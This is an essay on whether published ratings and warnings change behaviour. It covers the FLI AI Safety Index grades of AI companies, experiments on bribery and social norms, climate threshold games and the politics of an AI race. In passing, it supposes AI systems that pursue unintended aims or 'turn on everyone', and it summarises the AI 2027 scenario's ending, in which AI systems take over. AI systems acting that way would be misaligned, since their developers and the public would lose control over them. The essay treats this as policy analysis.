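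The Financial Action Task Force found a similar gap in its own results. In 2022, it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed were rated only low to moderate for how effectively their banks and other private businesses prevented money laundering and terrorist financing.

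The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this kind of response in American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News ranks every year. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they interviewed deans, staff and professors. Some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs so they could report a higher employment rate. Some moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, because the ranking did not then count part-time students' scores. Others discouraged professors from taking leave in the autumn, when the magazine counted teachers.

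Espeland and Sauder also found real changes that were not clearly improvements. Schools moved scholarship money toward applicants with high test scores and away from those with greater financial need. The ranking could also be self-fulfilling. Small and possibly meaningless differences in rank influenced where strong applicants went, which created real differences between schools the next year. Part of the score came from a reputation survey, and respondents who barely knew a school could rely on its previous rank.

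Publishing this ranking changed the schools a great deal, because they needed applicants and applicants used it to choose where to go. But people who study ratings have to ask both whether the rated organisation did anything and whether it did what mattered. The trafficking study shows that a new criminal law followed, which is a real change, but leaves mostly open whether it was the change that mattered.

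### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies' safety practices since December 2024. It calls its aim a "race to the top". Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a system before release. A panel of seven experts grades each company in up to six areas. A low grade carries no penalty, so the index comes closer than the government ratings to testing the effect of publication alone.

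| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The early leaders in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index made most of their improvement between the first two editions and have improved little since. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.67 points, and the next edition gave it 2.66. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points. The institute has also changed the indicators and the panel, so small movements in the scores may not reflect any change at the companies.

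Individual measures are more informative than grades. The publication of whistleblowing policies, which explain how employees can report dangers and what protects them if they do, is the best candidate for an effect of the index. In the summer of 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fragments. By the winter edition, Anthropic still had no public policy, but it had told the Future of Life Institute in response to the index's survey that it planned to share more soon. It then published a policy, and by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies that had done so.

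Anthropic therefore adopted a measure that the index had marked as missing, and told the index's team beforehand that it would. This suggests that the index had some influence, but other people were asking for the same thing. *Call on AI companies*, a campaign post, cited the index when urging the companies to publish their policies, so the index may have influenced Anthropic partly through campaigners. California had also passed a law, SB 53, that from January 2026 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Anthropic might have published its policy at about the same time without the index.

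OpenAI's case is evidence against the index having had an effect. The company published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, two months before the index's first edition. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that this followed a damaging public row over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. A longer version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is dated 12 January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which ran the campaign, had sent OpenAI an assessment of the earlier version, but OpenAI told the group that the revision was already under way.

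Meta made the largest gain in the 2026 edition, from sixth place to fourth. It published a more detailed safety framework (its plan for identifying and handling severe risks) and ran more internal and external tests. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and the use of AI systems inside the company. The institute asks for changes like these in its index, but it connects the fuller frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, and its reviewers mention a change of leadership at Meta. Nothing in the edition shows that either company acted because of its grade.

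Companies do respond to the index in one narrow way, by answering its survey. Five took part in the winter edition, which Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* presented as a first, and five did in 2026. But answering the survey is itself an indicator, so a company can earn credit just by completing it. In 2026 xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition, and its overall grade fell to F.

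The index is in some ways harder to game than a law school ranking, because its reviewers apply no fixed weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. But the institute relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose, cannot independently verify their claims, and admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing a document. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with the companies' policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company.

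Several expensive or restrictive measures are still missing after four editions. No company ran a *human uplift trial*, an experiment that measures how much an AI system helps people cause serious harm, for the main models that the 2026 edition examined. Almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Few frameworks contain numerical thresholds for when stronger safeguards become necessary, a gap the institute had also noted in earlier editions.

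Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their systems approached dangerous limits, and some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main news from the index's 2026 edition. A whistleblowing policy does little harm to a company's competitive position, whereas a unilateral pause could lose it the lead. The index graded all four companies throughout this period. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework even rose from C+ to B− in the edition that criticised its retreat, because reviewers still judged the framework the most detailed of the nine.

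Researchers would need a comparison to tell whether the index caused any of the improvements. They could check whether companies adopted the measures on the published list faster than equally costly ones that were not on it. They could also use the dates when companies joined the index, much as Kelley and Simmons used countries' inclusion in the trafficking report. Mistral entered only in 2026 and had no safety framework, so its conduct before and after could be part of such a test. The result would still be uncertain, because there are only nine companies, and new laws and constant press attention could also have influenced them.

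## Whether learning that others do not cooperate reduces cooperation

A company that reads the AI Safety Index learns its own grade and how little its competitors are doing. Research on ratings has mostly looked at how a grade affects the organisation that receives it. Norm hazard is the possibility that other readers who have been behaving well will stop once they see how many others are not. The relevant experiments mostly used ordinary citizens and students. Several are about bribery, because researchers can reproduce the temptation with small sums of money.

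### Bad news about bribery

Anti-corruption campaigns often tell the public how common corruption is, hoping that people will then demand an end to it. Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021), in *The Curse of Good Intentions*, tested whether such messages change what people do. In December 2019 and January 2020, interviewers visited a representative sample of 2,572 people at home in Lagos, Nigeria. Each person received at random either one of five short messages or none. One message described how widespread corruption was. Another reported that many religious leaders condemned it, and a third praised the Lagos State government's successes against it. The fourth presented corruption as a local problem that communities should fight themselves, and the fifth described it as theft of the taxes and fees that ordinary people pay.

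Of these people, 1,200 then played a game for real money, about 200 from each group. The player had $5 and believed that a stranger elsewhere in the city also had $5. The only decision was whether to pay a third party a bribe of $1.50, and the instructions used the word "bribe". A player who paid received the stranger's $5 and left with $8.50, while the stranger got nothing. If the player refused, both kept their $5. The extra $3.50 was worth having in a country with a minimum wage of about $79 a month. Players entered their choice on a tablet, out of the interviewer's sight. (The stranger did not exist, as the interviewers explained afterwards.)

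Among players who had received no message, 41% paid the bribe. Cheeseman and Peiffer also asked players how widespread they thought corruption was in Nigeria, how common it was among officials, and whether most people they knew had paid bribes. The 57% of players who scored above average are the "pessimists" in the table. The table shows the change in the probability of paying a bribe, in percentage points, compared with no message.

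| Message | All players | Pessimists | Other players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption is widespread | +13 | about +20 | no clear effect |
| Religious leaders condemn it | +10 | about +20 | no clear effect |
| The state government has had successes | no clear effect | about +12 | no clear effect |
| Communities should fight it locally | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
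| It steals people's taxes | no clear effect | about +12 | −15 |

The figures are imprecise. With 200 players in each group, a difference of up to about 10 points between two groups could easily be chance, and Cheeseman and Peiffer counted a result as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. Dividing the players in two makes the comparisons even less precise. The one encouraging result, for the tax message, depends on fewer than 90 people in each group, so it would be unwise to design a campaign around it. The result for the first message is more solid, and four of the five messages clearly moved the pessimists in the same direction.

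The Lagos result resembles norm hazard but fits the theory badly in some details. According to the theory, bad news weakens a norm by changing what people believe about each other. But people in Lagos who had just read that corruption was widespread did not rate it as more widespread than people who had read nothing. The theory also implies that people who had thought corruption was rare should react most, because they had the most to learn, just as only the mistaken firms changed course in the example of the ten firms and the safety rule. In Lagos, the people who reacted already thought corruption was very widespread, and even the good news about the state government made them more willing to pay.

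Cheeseman and Peiffer's explanation is *priming*, meaning that a message makes people think more about a subject without necessarily changing their opinion of it. A paragraph about corruption reminds readers of what they already believe, which for pessimists is that everybody pays bribes. The payoffs gave players no other reason to care how many other people in Lagos were paying bribes, because the bribe earned $3.50 regardless.

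The Lagos study is therefore good evidence that publicity about bad behaviour can encourage it, but weaker evidence that learning about bad behaviour does. An earlier survey experiment in Costa Rica by Corbacho and colleagues comes closer to showing the effect of learning. According to Cheeseman and Peiffer, people who read that a growing number of Costa Ricans were practising corruption were more likely to say they would bribe a police officer. The experiment had more than 4,000 participants, but it recorded only what they said they would do.

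Other surveys have given mixed results. In Jakarta, Peiffer found that four quite different messages all lowered people's confidence that ordinary citizens could easily join the fight against corruption. In Port Moresby, a message about how pervasive corruption was had no significant effect on attitudes to reporting it, but a message describing corruption as a local problem made people more favourable to reporting it. Cheeseman and Peiffer based a message on the Port Moresby local one, and it had no clear effect in Lagos.

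### Totals, shares and rankings

An accurate report can also give readers a wrong idea of how many people are misbehaving. For years, signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona warned visitors that thefts of petrified wood came to 14 tons a year, mostly a small piece at a time. This was true, but fewer than 5% of visitors took any. The park had about a million visitors a year, so a small share could do serious damage. Someone who read only the total could easily conclude that taking a piece was normal.

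Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested four signs there. They laid out marked pieces of wood along three paths and put a sign at the start of each. Every two hours, they counted the missing pieces and changed the signs. The study lasted five weeks and covered 2,655 visitors.

| What the sign said | Marked pieces stolen |
| --- | --- |
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
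| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |

Visitors stole the most wood when the sign said that many others had done so. But the most important comparison for norm hazard is between the first two signs, which both described what other people had done, and that difference was not statistically significant. Visitors stole 19 of 240 pieces when the sign said that many others had stolen wood, and 15 of 300 with the other sign. A single group taking several pieces could have accounted for much of the difference.

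The study also had no period without a sign. The request not to remove wood clearly worked better than the news about past thieves, but perhaps the request prevented theft and the news had no effect. According to a Macmillan textbook caption, visitors took more wood with the sign about past thieves than with no sign. The 2006 paper reports no such comparison, so the claim that the sign about past thieves caused theft needs other evidence.

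The park's managers kept their signs after Cialdini and colleagues reported their results. Rangers had interviewed visitors, who said that hearing about the scale of the thefts would make them less likely to steal. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, by Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, gives some reason to distrust such answers. It reports a survey of 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents' beliefs about what other people did predicted their own behaviour better than the other beliefs in the survey, yet they rated other people's behaviour as the least important reason for what they did. A company director who says that a competitor's lapses would make no difference may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

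Rankings raise a slightly different problem because readers use them to decide whom to trust. In *Unintended consequences of corruption indices*, Chapkovski (2023) asked 599 people in Moscow to guess how many out of 100 strangers in each of three Russian regions had reported heads after tossing a coin in private. The strangers earned an extra dollar if they reported heads. Some of the Muscovites saw regional statistics that included a corruption index, which gave Arkhangelsk 17 points out of 100 and Voronezh 81. Others saw the statistics without the index.

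Without the index, the Muscovites expected about 72 people in each region to report heads. With it, they expected 71 in Voronezh and 66 in Arkhangelsk. Their opinion of Voronezh hardly changed, but they thought better of Arkhangelsk, and in that sense the index worked as a reward for the cleaner region. Chapkovski instead describes the gap as a danger for people from regions with a bad score, since others come to think them less honest by comparison.

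The evidence on trust points more towards harm, but it is weaker. The Muscovites could send up to 100 cents to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Those who had seen the index sent 7 cents less to Voronezh than to Arkhangelsk, while those who had not seen it sent 2 cents less. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance. Among people who chose which statistics to see, those who picked the index sent Voronezh 11 cents less, but people who ask about corruption may be warier to begin with. These results suggest that a published ranking can change which partners people are willing to rely on, and players in an assurance game need that kind of trust. The results do not show whether anyone became less honest after seeing the index.

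### Good news about other people

Any such effect might also work in reverse, with people behaving better when they learn that others do. Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2022), in *Social norms of corruption in the field*, tested this in Manguzi, a town in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal. In surveys, fewer people there were reporting that they had paid bribes. At the end of July 2018, an assistant put up 20 posters around the town that read "Less and less people from KwaZulu-Natal pay bribes." Over several weeks, 311 people came to a mobile laboratory to play a bribery game for money, 124 of them during the week the posters were up.

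According to the paper's subtitle, such posters "can help to reduce bribery", but Cheeseman and Peiffer cite it as a study in which a message failed to make people reject bribery. Each description leaves out part of the result. Each participant in Manguzi decided whether to offer an official a bribe for a certificate and, in the role of the official, whether to accept one. While the posters were up, participants offered fewer bribes, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. They also accepted fewer bribes, a drop that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance before Köbis and colleagues controlled for demographic differences (p = 0.062) and easily passed it afterward (p < 0.001). Cheeseman and Peiffer are therefore right about offering bribes, which is also what their own game measured, but wrong if they mean that the posters had no effect.

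Unlike the Lagos messages, the posters changed beliefs. People thought bribery was less common while the posters were up, though they disapproved of it as much as before. They became more honest as officials rather than as citizens, which is odd given the payoffs. Compared with making an honest application, a citizen who offered a bribe gained 3 rand if the official accepted it and lost 5 if the official refused. Offering a bribe therefore paid only if the official was more than 62.5% likely to accept, so a selfish citizen who came to think bribery was rarer had a reason to stop offering. An official gained 8 rand by accepting, whatever anyone else did. If the result is real, the officials were following a norm rather than recalculating their chances.

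The posters' apparent effect on bribery may not be real. Köbis and colleagues compared different weeks in one town, so anything else that happened in those weeks could have influenced the players. On the first day of the posters, most participants were colleagues from one office who had agreed on what to say about how common bribery was, because matching answers earned money. The analysis accounts for that day, but nobody knows whether participants did the same on other days. The effect also disappeared after the posters came down. Chapkovski cites two other studies suggesting that good news about others' behavior influences people less than bad news. In one, people offered more bribes after seeing others do so, but did not offer fewer after seeing others hold back. In the other, information about other people's honesty did not make participants more honest.

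Research on climate change is more hopeful. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their fellow citizens would. On average, 69% said they would, but people guessed that only 43% of others would. People underestimated their fellow citizens' willingness in every country.

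People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle of the scale, which could explain part of this gap, but not all of it, because the average guess was below 50%. A more serious problem is that people can say they would give 1% of their income without having to give it, so their guesses about others might have been closer than their own answers to what people would really pay.

People who expected more of others were also more willing to contribute themselves, as conditional cooperators would be. But this could also be because people assume others are like them. The same team had therefore run an experiment in which a large sample of American adults each divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of the decisions. Beforehand, some participants learned the true share of Americans who were trying to fight global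 warming, or who thought that people should. Both figures were higher than most participants had supposed, and learning either one raised donations modestly. The increase was largest among people who doubted that global warming was real or dangerous. This is nearly the reverse of the result in Lagos, where messages against corruption backfired among the people with the most pessimistic views.

The climate studies also suggest that a diagnosis of coordination failure could include the number of people who would cooperate if others did, which can be much larger than the number already cooperating. In the ten-firm example, an inspector who found four firms complying could also have reported that eight were willing to comply if enough others did. That report would be just as accurate as the count alone, and would give the firms whose compliance depends on others a reason to try.

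### Knowing where a catastrophe begins

An assessment can also affect cooperation through what it reveals about the danger. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten students play a game in which a catastrophe made all ten lose money unless the group's contributions reached a threshold. The students could first make non-binding pledges. Most groups reached the threshold or came close when they knew exactly what it was. But when they knew only that it lay within a wide range, contributions collapsed and the catastrophe almost always occurred. Uncertainty about how much money the catastrophe would cost them made little difference.

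An example with simpler numbers shows why the threshold's location matters. Ten players have 20 chips each. A chip is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, and each player loses 40 if the group contributes too few. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. A player who expects the others to give 15 each can avoid losing 40 by giving 15 too. A player who expects the others to give nothing would waste any chips contributed, because one player's 20 chips can't reach the threshold. This is an assurance game, and pledges can help the players expect the better outcome.

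Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. This reduction is worth 0.4 to the player who gives the chip and 4 to the group, but the chip costs the player 1. Everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each player does better by keeping every chip, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The players still want to avoid the catastrophe as much as before, and they may trust one another just as much.

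In this example, the change comes when the range is 40 chips wide. In a narrower range, each chip lowers the risk by more than 2.5 points, which is worth more than 1 to the giver. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in a second set of experiments, published in 2014. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow, and almost always failed when it was wide.

A scientist who narrows the range of possible thresholds for disaster can therefore make cooperation much easier without changing what people think of each other. But an honest assessment might widen that range. If negotiators have settled on a limit that they treat as the threshold, and new research shows that the threshold could be almost anywhere, publishing the research might remove their reason to cooperate. Withholding it would leave them relying on a limit that could be far too lax. They would need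 another reason to keep their promises, such as penalties for breaking them, which Barrett and Dannenberg's students could not impose.

### Correcting beliefs and confirming them

The results of the Costa Rican survey and the American climate experiment fit the pattern of the ten-firm example, in which the effect of an accurate report depended on which way its readers had been mistaken. The evidence from the South African posters is limited but also fits.

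The Lagos results fit only if a message can both correct what people believe about others and remind them of what they already believe. The American participants were thinking about climate change anyway, and then received a figure that was better than they had expected. The messages in Lagos reminded pessimists of corruption but did not change their minds. Even the message about the government's successes contained no evidence that fewer ordinary people were paying bribes. Some readers may not have believed it, since there were later allegations that the governor it praised had misused public money.

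If this is right, an accurate figure might have worked better in Lagos than any of the five messages. In a 2019 survey, 44% of Nigerians said they had paid a bribe in the previous twelve months, but 96% of the pessimists agreed that most people they knew had paid one. The question about acquaintances had no time limit, so some of the pessimists could have been right. A message that most Nigerians had not paid a bribe that year would have been true, and good news to many readers.

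This explanation came after the results, though, and it does not explain why the tax message apparently worked on the less pessimistic players or why good examples failed to spread in the studies Chapkovski cites. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs, assign accurate good and bad news at random, and then measure both beliefs and behaviour. The Costa Rican and American experiments each tested only one kind of news. The threshold games are a separate matter because contributions there collapsed without any news about other people.

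### Governments and companies

The finding from Lagos probably applies least well to companies. It depended on a short reminder, and soon afterwards each player chose alone between two options on a screen. A company deciding whether to drop a safety test will usually discuss it for weeks, and its managers already think about their competitors without being reminded. They also know more about those competitors than a resident of Lagos knows about millions of other residents. In Chapkovski's experiment, the corruption index did not change what Muscovites thought of people from Moscow, perhaps because they already had an opinion. Companies that watch each other closely should likewise find fewer surprises in a report about their rivals.

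Evidence that others do not cooperate could cause a much larger reaction among a few rivals than in a city. One more bribe makes no difference to Lagos, and nobody can retaliate against a stranger for paying it. If one of only three rivals lapses, each of the others loses half the restraint it was counting on. Each can also punish the lapse, and fear of punishment may have kept all three cooperating. Evidence of secret cheating could therefore end an agreement among three governments faster than it would change the habits of a city. It could also save the agreement if the other two governments used it to demand inspections.

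The most important difference is the ability to bargain. People in the bribery experiments could not respond to bad news by proposing a rule for everybody, as governments did for CFCs. Students in the threshold games could make pledges, but they still failed to avert the danger when the threshold was uncertain. Their game was closer to a negotiation between states than the bribery games were, because ten players facing a common danger had to decide how much each would give up. However, they played briefly for small sums, answered to no voters or shareholders, and could not sign a binding treaty.

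Kelley and Simmons found that countries in the American trafficking report became more likely to make trafficking a crime, even though the report also showed them how many other governments were falling short. This does not show that norm hazard is weak among states, because the study measured what happened to countries that came under pressure. Norm hazard would appear among governments with good grades, if they relaxed their efforts after seeing how many of their neighbours had bad ones. Researchers could look for this in the same data, for example by checking whether a country with a good grade enforced its laws less after its neighbours' grades fell.

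Several AI developers have indicated that they are conditional cooperators by rewriting their promises to pause dangerous work so that the promises depend on what competitors do. Under such a promise, an accurate report that a competitor has gone ahead can release the company from its commitment, even if no one there feels that a norm has weakened.

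## Whether warning of an AI race speeds it up

A company that will pause only if its competitors hold back has to judge whether they are racing, partly from what politicians, executives and researchers publish about them. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the AI race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. On this view, race framing can do harm even if nobody is racing.

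Two publications made the claim more bluntly in 2019. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of ethical guidelines, the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. *Killer Apps*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that governments had less to fear from falling behind than from everyone deploying unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race.

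People often confuse two AI races, one between the United States and China and one between companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the first is largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and almost only Westerners describe this one as a race. On this argument, the real race is between companies, most of them American. If so, the claim about China resembles the false rumour about Millingville's bank, and better information about China could weaken it, but the claim about companies is accurate and needs no correction.

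### Racing without a reason to race

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race without a good reason to. For example, chess champions might play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She worries that the word "race" excuses people who impose large risks on others and people who give up on coordination because they assume their rivals will never stop.

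As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rushed AI system has a 40% chance of turning on everyone, in which case each of two countries loses 200. If a system is loyal, the country that builds it first gains 100 and the other loses 50. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows country A's average payoff.

| A's choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes, and only the first system matters | Rival rushes, and either system can cause the disaster |
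| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0 | −110 | −110 |
| A rushes | −20 | −65 | −119 |

If only the first system matters, A should hold back when its rival does and rush when its rival rushes, as in the assurance game, so news that the rival is rushing would speed A up. If either system can cause the disaster, two rushed systems bring a 64% chance of it. A then does better by holding back no matter what the rival does, so the same news gives it no reason to hurry.

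The danger of the technology matters at least as much as the rival's speed. If a rushed system had only a 10% chance of turning on everyone, rushing would be A's better choice in all three columns. A government that believes the chance is 10% when it is really 40% would learn much more from a report on the danger than from one on its rival. If a warning about a race covers only the rival's speed, it omits the fact that might have persuaded its reader to stop.

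### How talk of rivalry weakens rules

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2026 paper with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies have used the race with China in lobbying. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of the four, draws on that research. It dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year, companies were using those fears to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

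AI companies and investors came to cite competition with China routinely in policy debates. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on President Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it up in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data.

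Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, explains how this argument could spread from one country to another. Officials fear that a rival will dominate AI, so they come to value every month of extra speed above any reduction in risk from oversight. They remove safeguards, and officials in the rival country do the same for the same reason. Abiri calls the first step the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead will last, regulation slows developers down a lot, and moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer on balance.

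Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a good reason to doubt that a lead gained by weakening rules will last. But a senator who hears that the gap has nearly closed could just as easily decide there is no time for regulation, so Abiri's evidence might encourage the behaviour he warns against.

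Lobbyists often warned that regulation would make America lose the AI race, but there is much less evidence that this argument succeeded. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the reasons he published concerned its focus on the largest models. A year later he signed another AI safety law, SB 53. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Race arguments were common in all these debates, and the results were mixed.

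The idea of a race with China has also been used to support opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to keep China from reaching powerful AI first. Trump's adviser David Sacks wanted to sell American technology as widely as possible, and he too called this winning the race. People who already want a policy can evidently use the race to justify it. If nobody had mentioned China, companies opposed to SB 1047 would presumably have argued about jobs and innovation instead. But unlike those arguments, the argument about China implies that a safety rule achieves nothing even if the danger is real, because the rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

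### The armed forces

The effect is easier to see in military policy, where officials have stated the trade-off openly. Lawfare reports that when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a variety of systems, he said that in military AI "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between humans and AI. He gave the rival's speed as his reason for accepting a system that might not do what its operators want.

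Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the United States will end up weaker against China if fear of China leads the armed forces to accept AI systems that fail or that an enemy can manipulate. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Unreliable American systems would make it come true even if China did nothing new.

A real arms race need not lower safety standards. The engineer Chauncey Starr worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and later developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power a society should accept. During the Cold War he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure the risk and let the public and its representatives decide how much to tolerate. The example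 is a little too favourable, because Starr's limit applied to power stations, while the weapons programmes of the same period exposed soldiers and nearby residents to fallout from open-air tests.

### People who want to win and people who want to stop

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, an AI data company that sold services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. By contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, opposes the race. It argues that a race could end in defeat, in war or in humans losing control of AI, and urges the United States not to provoke one.

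Critics who blame "race talk" in general don't distinguish between warning of an AI race and calling for one. That is unfair to the purpose of Rendall and colleagues, but the critics may be right about some of the effects, because readers often remember a paper's description of the race and forget its recommendation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the first country to build superintelligence might dominate the world, which is also the main reason for wanting to be first.

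Warnings about AI may have sped up a race under President Biden. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: that AI as capable as humans was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Some of the people and institutions that influenced the administration had become interested in AI because they worried about global catastrophes. Jason Matheny, who helped shape the 2022 restrictions on chip exports, had researched risks to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on such risks, funded two of the policy institutes involved. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. This makes the account more credible, because Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate its funder's part in a race.

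The restrictions were meant to slow China down, so they are only partly an example of a warning that sped everyone up. But Chinese officials also learned from them that the United States considered AI decisive and intended to stay ahead. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes the same trade-off in how people talk about AI, where framing it as us against them wins government support but also gives China a reason to join the race.

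Some people belong to both groups. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 warning that the free world's survival depended on reaching advanced AI before China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may believe what he wrote, but he also earns money if readers act on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that democracies scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips, but called for a slower pace two years later.

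### The reply that the rivalry is real

Defenders of race framing reply that the United States and China are rivals whatever anyone calls them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted part of this in 2018, noting that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence. On this view, leaving the rivalry out of an analysis would make it less accurate without changing anyone's plans.

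Silence would also deprive officials of the public research on China they need to check claims made to them in private. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

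Such research only partly supports the reply. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI applications through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. The country's latest five-year plan mentions only exploring ways to develop it. The government has not gathered computing power into one national project, which an all-out attempt would probably need. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A country can be a serious commercial and military rival without joining such a race.

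What Americans say about an AI race could influence what China does, but the only direct evidence in Transformer's article is an anecdote. In the summer of 2025, the American researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark cannot show that Chinese policy changed, and the participant was reacting to an official policy, which would have mattered to Beijing even without the word "race".

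### *AI 2027* as a test

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as each uses AI to speed up its research. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and AI systems take over the world. In the other, an American committee slows development long enough to make OpenBrain's system safe, while China continues and ends up with a weaker system that it does not control.

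Kokotajlo and his co-authors anticipated the objection in a footnote, where they denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped the events in their scenario would not happen. One of them, Scott Alexander, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he hoped the scenario would make rapid progress seem plausible, or at least get critics to say exactly where they disagreed. The footnote is about their motives, but a scenario can still have an effect that its authors did not want.

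Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Much of the criticism the post answers concerned how fast AI would improve. But the scenario, which was meant to show where an AI race leads, also prompted an argument about who would win the race. Several critics thought it underestimated China, and the team promised another post to defend its prediction that the United States would stay ahead.

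Its best-known reader was Vice President JD Vance. In an interview soon afterwards, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

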